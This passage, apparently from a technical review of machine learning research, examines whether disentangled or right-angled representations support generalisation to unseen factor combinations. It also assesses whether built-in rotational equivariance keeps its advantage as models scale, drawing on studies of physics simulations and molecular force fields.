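Accuracy on new combinations rose for every method, but separation improved for only one, so capacity explains these gains better than separation does. Among the vector codes, Yang and colleagues did find that better separation went with higher classification accuracy, but not with better predictions of numerical values.

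Both studies held out combinations at random, so most test pictures probably closely resembled pictures in the training set. A score of 98% on such a test does not show that a network could draw squares on the right if it had never seen any there during training.

### Correlated factors

Leaving out a combination also makes the factors correlated. If red squares, blue squares and red circles are equally common and blue circles are missing, the correlation between colour c and shape s is −0.5. A method that rewards statistical independence then penalises the correct code.

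Suppose size and hue are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. A code with one number for size and one for hue then has two dependent numbers, whereas the sum and difference of size and hue, rescaled to equal variance, are independent. A penalty on dependence is therefore lower for the code that mixes the factors than for the code that separates them. When the factors were independent, the penalty was the same for both codes.

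Träuble and colleagues found this kind of distortion in practice in 2021. They trained disentanglement methods on data with correlated factors, and the methods learned codes that reflected the correlations, as Tonnaer's *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations* reports. This matters for shortcuts because the cow and the grass are correlated in the data where a developer would like to separate them. But the distortion cannot explain why Montero and colleagues' decoder failed, since that decoder received the correct factors.

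### Memorised pictures on top of each other

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, studied failures that arise after the factors have been encoded. Their networks received a column x and a row y through separate inputs and had to draw a blurred spot at that position. Training covered every column and every row but left out all positions in a central square.

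When asked for a position in the missing square, the networks drew several spots. Liang and colleagues found that these outputs were close to a superposition of memorised pictures, some from the same column as the requested position and others from the same row.

A grid of three columns and three rows shows the effect. Suppose training includes a picture of a spot in every cell except the centre. Four of these pictures share a column or a row with the centre, and averaging them gives these brightnesses:

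| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| Row 2 | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| Row 3 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |

The network uses both inputs, but it matches them to training pictures that share either the column or the row. To draw the spot, it needs the place where both match. Every training picture is dark at the centre, so no weighted sum of whole training pictures can be bright there.

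Liang and colleagues also measured how well each layer kept the factors apart. They compared the change in a layer's activity after a small step in x with the change after a small step in y. Their score is 1 when the two changes are at right angles and 0.5 when they are identical. The score fell from layer to layer, so the networks mixed factors that had been separate at the input.

Mixing can spoil generalisation in the earlier linear rule. Suppose a later layer adds a third feature, m·c·s, which depends on both colour and shape. The three training pictures then no longer determine the weights. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to the smallest weights that fit, and these give the blue circle a shape score of 1 − 4/(3 + 1/m²).

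| Size m of the mixed feature | Score for the blue circle (correct: +1) |
|---|---|
| No mixed feature | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.23 |

The model still receives the separate inputs c and s in every row of the table, but it classifies the blue circle as a square when the mixed feature is large enough. The same bias toward large features makes gradient training favour shortcuts.

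### Drawing each factor separately

Liang and colleagues restored generalisation in two ways. One was an architecture that gave each column value and each row value its own picture-sized grid of weights, with a penalty that limited how many independent patterns each grid could combine. The grids then developed stripes, vertical for columns and horizontal for rows, and the network drew spots in the missing region. Without the penalty, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on missing ones.

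The other was to add training pictures that showed each factor alone, as a full-height stripe for a column or a full-width stripe for a row. After training only on stripes, the network drew a cross when given a new pair of coordinates. Adding some ordinary spots from outside the missing region taught it to keep only the crossing point.

The stripes help because they reduce the task to simple arithmetic. Adding a vertical and a horizontal stripe of brightness 1 gives 2 where they cross and 1 along the rest of each stripe. Subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the crossing point. This rule is the same at every position, so a network can learn it from some positions and apply it to others.

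Including stripes in the training data greatly reduced the number of examples needed to place spots correctly 90% of the time. With spots alone, that number grew roughly as N³, where N is the width of the picture in pixels. With stripes included, the total grew in proportion to N. Doubling the width therefore requires about eight times as many examples with spots alone and about twice as many with stripes included.

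These experiments explain why a perfectly separated code fails more convincingly than the earlier experiments do, but the task is very simple. The remedies also depend on knowing what each factor looks like by itself. A stripe can show a column without a row, but a photograph of an animal's shape always shows it at some size. Liang and colleagues do not claim their approach works everywhere, and leave tests on standard datasets to future work.

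### Linear codes at right angles

Drawing a picture from factors is harder than reading factors from a picture's code, which may need only a linear rule. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a code must look like if such rules are to work on every combination. They require the following:

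1. The rules can represent every combination of factor values.
2. Rules trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all of them.
3. Different permitted training sets lead to the same predicted probabilities.

The theorem assumes a fixed encoder, k factors with two values each, and linear rules trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The training set can be either any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of the total, or one starting combination plus k others that each change a different factor. With two factors, both options mean three of the four combinations.

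Under these assumptions, the code must be a sum with one vector for each factor value. Changing one factor must also move the code at right angles to the change caused by any other factor. A two-dimensional example shows why the angle matters:

| | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angled code | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Slanted code | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

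Both codes are sums, and in both, a straight line can separate red from blue in all four pictures. If a colour classifier trains on the slanted code without the blue circle, the maximum-margin boundary is "first number minus second number equals ½", which also classifies the blue circle correctly. If the red circle is missing instead, the boundary is "first number equals ½", which misclassifies the red circle as blue. With the right-angled code, the boundary is "first number equals ½" in both cases, and it classifies all four pictures correctly.

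The proof generalises this example. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum-margin rule. If the probabilities must also stay the same when the training set changes, every training picture must lie exactly on the margin. The colour score then cannot change when the shape changes, so each factor makes a fixed addition to the code. The weights of the colour rule point along the line from red to blue, and changing the shape must move the code perpendicular to those weights. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that this geometry is sufficient under the same assumptions.

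This result is compatible with the poor performance of disentanglement scores. Rotating the right-angled code by 45 degrees makes each of its numbers depend on both colour and shape, which lowers a score that measures whether each number depends on only one factor. But the maximum-margin boundary rotates with the code, so every prediction stays the same. The slanted code can fail even though it has a separate direction for each factor.

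### How close existing encoders come

Uselis and colleagues examined existing image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They averaged the codes of all pictures that share a factor value and tested how well sums of these averages reproduced individual codes. The encoders scored 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the sums reproduce the codes exactly, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions for different factors was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network (0 means a right angle).

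Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and found that encoders whose codes were closer to a sum were more accurate on new combinations. This is a correlation across models, so better training could improve the codes' geometry and the accuracy separately.

The strict theorem also does not rule out partial success with a different geometry. The slanted code, for example, still works when only the blue circle is missing. Uselis and colleagues note that developers normally train an encoder once, on one dataset, whereas in their theory the encoder stays fixed while the rules are retrained on different data. They suggest studying weaker stability requirements.

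The assumption of linear rules matters too. Linear rules for k factors need a code of at least k dimensions, however many values each factor has. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is possible if only a few concepts are present at once. With a million possible concepts and 100 present, nonlinear methods could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while linear ones would need about 20,000, more than the few thousand in a typical language model.

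In such a code, each concept can have its own direction even though no linear rule detects it reliably. A linear classifier may therefore work on familiar combinations of concepts but fail on new ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a method that solves for the few active concepts in each input recovered new combinations almost perfectly when given the true directions. The main difficulty was learning those directions from data.

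### Multiplying roles by fillers

The constraints so far concern where a code puts each factor. Another approach fixes the operations that combine factors and take them apart. A tensor product representation gives each attribute a role vector r and each value a filler vector f. It multiplies every role by its filler and adds the results:

O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ

The product r ⊗ f is a table whose entry in row a and column b is r_a·f_b. Let the colour role be (0.6, 0.8) and the shape role (0.8, −0.6), which are perpendicular and have length 1. Let red and square both be (1, 0), and blue and circle both be (0, 1). Colours and shapes can share fillers because the role determines whether (0, 1) means blue or circle.

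| Object | First row of O | Second row of O |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1.4, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1.4) | (0, 0.2) |

Multiplying the first row by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the results, gives an object's colour. For the blue circle, this gives (0, 0.84 + 0.16) = (0, 1), which is blue. The same calculation gives the colour of any object, including new combinations, even though the numbers in the table mix colour with shape. To turn a red circle blue, a network can subtract the colour role times red and add the colour role times blue, without using the shape.

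Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) built these operations into a network layer in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*. The layer can find stored objects with a given value in one role, extract their value in another, and attach the result to a new role. They tested it on a substitution task in which the network received two objects and an instruction naming a factor, and had to return the first object with that factor copied from the second.

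The training data left out red squares, squares on the right, or large figures on the right. Some tests put one of these missing combinations in the input, and others required the network to produce one from two familiar objects. Averaged over five random seeds, a single layer of TPR-Attention had a lower loss on the missing combinations than ordinary attention or a residual network.

The advantage persisted when Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz added a part that depended on two factors at once, such as a mixture of shape and colour. This is harder because changing the colour also changes the mixed part. They cite earlier work in which models with well-separated codes failed when factors interacted.

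These results show that the operations help when the roles and fillers are already known. The researchers supplied both by hand instead of having the network learn them from pictures, and the task closely matches what the layer does. They report loss curves rather than accuracy, and they compare only single layers, so the advantage might not hold in deeper networks.

In *Support×Operation Factorization*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to a pretrained image encoder. They edited the floor, wall or object in a picture by changing its hue, inverting its colours or adding stripes. A classifier then had to identify the place and type of edit from the change in the encoder's output, with one of the nine pairings missing from training.

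A classifier that multiplied a score for the place by a score for the type reached 84.1% accuracy on missing pairings, compared with 65.3% for one that measured the edits without separating the two. Both classifiers had extra training on which edits shared a type. In a separate test, the multiplying classifier had to work out the grid of places and types from only a label for each pairing. It scored 76.9% on these pictures and 56.9% on scenes from another simulator. Multiplying the scores therefore helps, but finding the right factors remains difficult even with a strong encoder.

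### Swapping words in commands

Symmetry is another kind of constraint. SCAN is a dataset that pairs simple commands with the actions they require, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. In one test, "jump" appears in the training data only by itself, and the network must then carry out commands such as "jump twice". Ordinary sequence networks do very badly on this test.

Gordon and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a network f that is equivariant to swapping words of the same kind. Let g exchange "walk" with "jump" in commands and WALK with JUMP in actions. If f(gx) = g f(x) and the network outputs WALK WALK for "walk twice", it must output JUMP JUMP for "jump twice". Their network solved nearly all of the new "jump" commands. It did poorly on commands that required longer outputs than those in training, as expected, because swapping words doesn't make a sequence longer.

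By the same reasoning, a network that is equivariant to swapping red and blue, and correctly labels a red circle, must also label a blue circle correctly. This guarantee applies to the whole path from input to output, whereas a separated code constrains only one layer, which is why later layers could mix the factors again in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

But the designer has to know the swaps in advance, including which word goes with which action. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network also handled new combinations of invented words, without built-in symmetry.

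### Neither sufficient nor necessary

A code with a separate part for each factor is not sufficient for generalising to new combinations, because decoders given perfectly separated factors still failed. Nor is it necessary, since the rotated code and the tensor product table mix factors in every number and still give the right answers. Right-angled directions are both necessary and sufficient, but only under Uselis and colleagues' assumptions about linear rules and repeated training on different data.

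Even an ideal representation cannot make up for missing evidence about the label. With two factors that each take two values, the theorem requires examples of three of the four combinations. If every cow is photographed on grass and every camel on sand, the data contain only two.

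## Whether the benefit of built-in symmetry lasts as models grow

Many experiments on built-in symmetry used small networks and little data, which limited how well the unconstrained models could learn the symmetry from data. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" suggests that more computation would remove the advantage of building it in, and AlphaFold 3 reached leading accuracy without equivariant layers. Researchers can test this by training models of many sizes, with and without the symmetry, and comparing how quickly their losses fall.

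The loss of a well-tuned network often follows a power law in the compute C, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes:

L(C) = F / C^γ

Ten times the compute multiplies a model's loss by 10^(−γ), where γ is the scaling exponent. If two models have the same exponent and one has half the loss of the other, it has half the loss at every compute budget. If the exponents differ, the ratio between the losses changes with compute, and the model with the larger exponent eventually has the lower loss.

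### Falling and colliding objects

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared two transformers on simulations of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. Each transformer received the objects' surfaces at two moments, as about 5,500 triangles on average, and predicted where the triangles' corners would be a moment later. The task has an exact symmetry, because rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the outcome in the same way.

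One network was a standard transformer, and the other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which the same four researchers had introduced in 2023. It represents points, directions and rotations as blocks of 16 numbers and processes them only with operations that respect the symmetry. The two networks were otherwise similar. Both ignored the order of the triangles, restricted half of their attention to triangles of the same object, and moved each object as a rigid body.

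The researchers trained both networks with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations and tried several model sizes at each budget. The lowest achievable losses followed these curves:

- Standard transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- Equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant model's loss was lower by about a factor of 2 across the budgets tested. The fitted curves give a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget and 1.8 at the largest. If extended, they would cross near 10²⁷ operations. But the 95% confidence intervals for the exponents overlap (0.213 to 0.284 for the standard model and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one), so the results are compatible with a gap that never closes. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim beyond the budgets they tested, the largest of which was about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models at the time.

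Halving the standard transformer's loss takes about 13 times as much compute (2^(1/0.268)), so a factor of 2 in loss amounts to a large saving in compute, at least when measured in operations.

In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. With few examples, each repeated thousands of times, the standard transformer fell far behind the equivariant model. Augmenting its training data with randomly transformed copies made it as data-efficient as the equivariant model. When each example occurred only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead. Augmentation can therefore make up for scarce data, but it did not provide the equivariant model's saving in compute.

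The best use of additional compute also differed between the two networks. With ten times the compute, the best standard transformer is about twice as large and trains on five times as much data, while the best equivariant transformer is almost five times as large and trains on twice as much data. Brehmer and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a few geometric channels are enough to represent free fall, while detecting collisions takes ordinary capacity in either network. If so, built-in symmetry mainly reduces the compute needed for the easy part of the task, which might be why it did not improve the exponent.

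The 1,000 test sequences came from the same simulator and settings as the 400,000 training sequences, so these losses measure accuracy on scenes like those in training.

### Energies and forces in molecules

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with compute. Their networks predicted a molecule's energy, which stays the same when the molecule rotates, and the force on each atom, which rotates with the molecule. Each network trained once on each of 34 million examples of electrically neutral molecules.

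They compared four networks in which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours. The table shows the exponents, what they imply for a tenfold increase in compute, and the loss the fitted curves give at 10¹⁷ operations.

| Network | Geometric features | Compute exponent | Loss left after ten times the compute | Loss at 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw directions and distances | 0.142 | 72% | 0.48 |
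| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 67% | 0.35 |
| GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% | 0.15 |
| eSEN | High-order equivariant features | 0.403 | 40% | 0.11 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the unconstrained network's loss to eSEN's loss by 1.8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that equivariance matters more at larger scale.

However, EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations by design, so the differences among them must have another cause. GemNet-OC has only invariant features, yet its exponent is much better than EGNN's, which has equivariant vectors. GemNet-OC's messages depend on four atoms at a time, while EGNN's depend on two. GemNet-OC also uses neighbours up to 10 ångströms away instead of 6, and has 4 layers instead of 12.

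The order of a feature describes how finely it varies with direction. In a plane, cos θ has order 1 and cos 4θ has order 4. Suppose an atom has four neighbours at the corners of a square, in the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The sum of cos kθ over the neighbours is 0 for k = 1, 2 and 3, but 4 for k = 4. If the square is rotated, the sine and cosine sums for orders 1 to 3 are still 0, while the order-4 sums change with the angle. A network that keeps only the sums up to order 3 therefore cannot distinguish between rotations of the square.

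This may be why high-order features help so much with molecules. Raising eSEN's maximum order from 2 to 4 improved its compute exponent, with the rest of the architecture unchanged. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, but because both versions are equivariant, it shows the value of angular detail within an equivariant network and not how much the symmetry itself contributes.

The test set was 27,000 held-out examples from the same collection of neutral molecules. The large difference between the unconstrained network and eSEN remained in another experiment, on four million examples that also included metal complexes, electrolytes and biomolecules. The test examples again came from the same collection as the training examples.

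### Why the two studies disagree

The fairest test of symmetry among the four molecular networks compares the unconstrained network with EGNN, because both pass messages that depend on two atoms and use the same neighbourhood, although they differ in depth. Their exponents differ by only 0.03. Brehmer and colleagues found a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, but their confidence intervals were too wide to distinguish it from zero.

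The Geometric Algebra Transformer also resembles EGNN more than eSEN, because its geometric features are single numbers and vectors, with nothing of higher order. The two studies therefore agree fairly well that low-order equivariance gives an advantage with little or no change in the exponent. The large exponent came from a kind of network that Brehmer and colleagues did not test.

The tasks also differ. The forces in a molecule depend on the angles among many atoms, which high-order features describe directly. A collision depends on whether two surfaces touch, which may still be hard for a network to work out even with the symmetry built in. Neither study tested this explanation.

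The studies' exponents are not directly comparable because Brehmer and colleagues measured squared error, while the loss formula that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh give adds up unsquared errors in energy and force. If squared error falls as C^(−0.268), the typical error falls only as C^(−0.134).

The narrow confidence intervals on the fitted exponents also understate the uncertainty. For EGNN, one fitting method gave an exponent of 0.173, with an interval from 0.169 to 0.178, while another gave 0.195. This discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN, but it matters for a difference of 0.03. The largest eSEN had only 3.7 million parameters, so extrapolating its curve to much larger models is also risky.

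### Symmetry in the loss

A developer can instead leave the architecture unconstrained and encourage symmetry during training. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested this by rotating each molecule in five random ways and penalising the unconstrained network when its predictions differed from the correspondingly rotated answers. The compute exponent stayed at about 0.14. Each training step now processed six versions of a molecule instead of one, so the network needed about six times the compute to reach the same loss. With the same compute, its loss would be about 29% higher (6^0.142 = 1.29).

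The penalty is close to ordinary data augmentation, which also helped only when data were scarce. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network overfitted when trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. With augmentation, it recovered an exponent of about 0.14, but the gap between it and eSEN kept growing.

Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, applied the penalty to the network's internal code. Let f(m) be a transformer's code for molecule m. A second, small network T receives the code and a rotation g, and tries to predict the code of the rotated molecule. Training then includes the penalty

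‖f(gm) − T(g, f(m))‖²

The designers don't have to decide how the code should transform, because T learns this. They call the method TransIP.

TransIP trains a transformer with an internal symmetry penalty. With one million training molecules, its average force error was 255 millielectronvolts per ångström, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained with augmentation. With four million, the force errors were 147 and 180, and the energy errors were almost equal. The penalty can therefore do better than augmentation, though its advantage shrank as the data grew.

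The comparison at larger sizes is less reliable because the large augmented model probably did not train properly. As the augmented transformer grew from 14 million to 302 million parameters, its force error rose from 180 to 485, while TransIP's fell to 58. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer on molecules, and it stopped improving early. These failures show that plain transformers can be hard to train on this task, but they do not show that augmentation is limited in general.

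### The cost in speed

Elhag and colleagues also trained TransIP for 80 passes and compared it with published equivariant networks. The table gives errors in thousandths of an electronvolt and speeds measured on the same chip. The small eSEN in the table is the version that computes forces from the energy, as TransIP does.

| Network | Energy error per atom | Force error per ångström | Atoms per second |
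|---|---|---|---|
| TransIP, 14 million parameters | 3.99 | 31.9 | 160,000 |
| TransIP, 85 million parameters | 2.22 | 20.4 | 70,000 |
| TransIP, 302 million parameters | 1.60 | 14.7 | 25,000 |
| eSEN, small | 1.89 | 11.1 | 15,000 |
| eSEN, medium | 1.32 | 6.8 | – |
| GemNet-OC | 1.13 | 9.0 | – |

The largest TransIP was faster than the small eSEN and predicted energies more accurately, but it predicted forces less accurately. The medium eSEN and GemNet-OC predicted both more accurately than the largest TransIP. The dataset's developers had held the test set's chemical compositions out of training, so the test covers a shift in composition but not in orientation.

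Operation counts can understate how long an equivariant model takes to train. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, two models with the same nominal number of operations could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. The equivariant transformer used the chips less efficiently because it ran many small operations. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of its 13-fold saving, although better software could recover some of the lost time.

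Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured both operations and training time, and the equivariant networks had the better exponents by both measures. A constant slowdown can outweigh a better exponent only up to a certain scale. If eSEN were ten times slower per operation, for example, its curve would shift but keep its slope.

However, combining high-order features takes a lot of computation. With the simplest method, the amount grows as the sixth power of the maximum order, so going from order 2 to order 4 multiplies it by 64. Designers therefore often leave out the higher-order features and try to rebuild them from products of lower-order ones.

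In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) showed how this can fail. They fitted an equivariant network, MACE, to the electronic structure of one slightly distorted gold crystal and tested it on 99 others. The atoms' surroundings are close to a three-dimensional version of the square example, so the low orders nearly vanish, and products of these tiny numbers provide little information. Truncated versions of MACE could fit the training crystal, but on the other crystals they often did no better than predicting zero for the missing orders.

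MACE succeeded when it kept all the necessary orders. The Point-Edge Transformer (PET), an unconstrained model, also succeeded, although its smallest version needed a modified output stage for the highest order. The smallest PET was 1.7 times faster than a MACE of the same size with all the necessary orders. The problem here was the approximation used to reduce the equivariant network's computation, not the symmetry itself.

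### How symmetric an unconstrained model becomes

In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how well PET learns rotational symmetry from randomly rotated training examples. They rotated each test structure in many ways, rotated the predictions back, and calculated how much the predictions varied.

For example, suppose the true energy is 10 and a model predicts 10.3, 10.4, 10.3 and 10.2 in four orientations. Its root-mean-square error is 0.308, and the standard deviation across orientations is 0.071. Averaging the four predictions makes the model perfectly symmetric but lowers the error only to 0.300.

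When a structure was rotated, PET's predictions varied by a median of 10% of its error for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. PET had been trained with random rotations and was tested on structures from the same dataset as its training structures. If this variation and the rest of the error combine as in Elesedy and Zaidi's formula, removing even a 31% variation would lower the typical error by only about 5%.

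Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results support the same conclusion. When they averaged their unconstrained network's predictions over 32 rotations, its loss fell only slightly, and the scaling exponent for model size did not change. So most of the network's error was common to all orientations. When built-in symmetry helps a lot on such data, it must do so mainly by making the parts of the task other than the symmetry itself easier to learn.

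PET learned some kinds of symmetry more easily than others. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its predicted forces hardly changed when the structure rotated, but then they began to rotate with it, as vectors should. One component of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes.

Domina and colleagues also trained PET to predict only the order-8 part of a molecule's electron density from distances and direction vectors. To give an idea of the difficulty, computing cos 8θ from cos θ in a plane takes a polynomial of degree eight. After 2,000 passes, PET was still predicting zero. Adding input features up to order 4 or 8 solved the problem, but adding them only up to order 2 did not. These features gave the network useful structure without constraining its output, so it still had to learn the symmetry from rotated examples.

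In the follow-up study, Abbott and colleagues tested whether PET's remaining asymmetry shrinks as the model grows. They trained versions with 2.8 million to 64.9 million parameters to predict molecular dipoles, the magnetic shielding of atomic nuclei, and electron densities. Larger models were more accurate and more symmetric, with a few exceptions for individual components.

But asymmetry did not always become a smaller share of the error. For the order-3 and order-4 parts of the density, asymmetry fell by a factor of three to four from the smallest model to the largest, but the rest of the error fell almost as much, so asymmetry remained at least half as large as the rest. Averaging several separately trained models also reduced asymmetry, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of models. Eight models cut it by a factor of about 2.8 but required nearly eight times the computation.

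### Rare molecules and unfamiliar directions

A model with low loss on familiar data may still perform poorly when the data shift. In the earlier robot-arm recordings, the unconstrained model nearly matched the equivariant one in the original orientation but not after random rotations. The two scaling studies measured loss only on familiar data and included no spurious feature whose association with the answer changed. Their exponents therefore do not show whether larger equivariant models rely less on shortcuts.

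Abbott and colleagues' results on rare molecules give some evidence about how well learned symmetry holds where training data is sparse. They used PET to predict the spectra of 7,184 molecules from a separate benchmark. Most predictions were very accurate, and the failures were concentrated among molecules whose chemistry was rare in training. The poorly predicted spectra also varied much more with the molecule's orientation than the others did. For one molecule, the match with the reference spectrum ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on its orientation.

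Averaging over orientations noticeably improved only one of the poor spectra that Abbott and colleagues screened, so they think the asymmetry probably results from gaps in the training data rather than causing the errors. Built-in symmetry would make such predictions consistent across orientations, but the network would still lack examples of the unfamiliar chemistry.

*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (Wang, 2026) reports that equivariant world models predicted better when data were scarce, but that this advantage disappeared with scale. The group coordinate, such as the angle of a scene's rotation, was still easy to read from the equivariant model's internal representation. This could help a system that needs to know the angle, even if the built-in symmetry no longer improves predictions.

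Wang also used scenes from one range of directions to estimate how many steps ahead each model's predictions could be trusted, then checked the estimates in other directions. In a simulated 3D task, the equivariant model never overestimated in any of three training runs. One unconstrained model overestimated in 40% of checks, which fell to 11% after calibration on four ranges of directions. A second never overestimated, but its estimates were too cautious to meet Wang's standard for usefulness, and a third failed to train properly. In a circular 2D arena, the unconstrained, augmented and equivariant models all gave safe estimates after calibration on a single range. Wang attributes this to the arena looking much the same from every direction, which makes even an ordinary convolutional network nearly insensitive to rotation.
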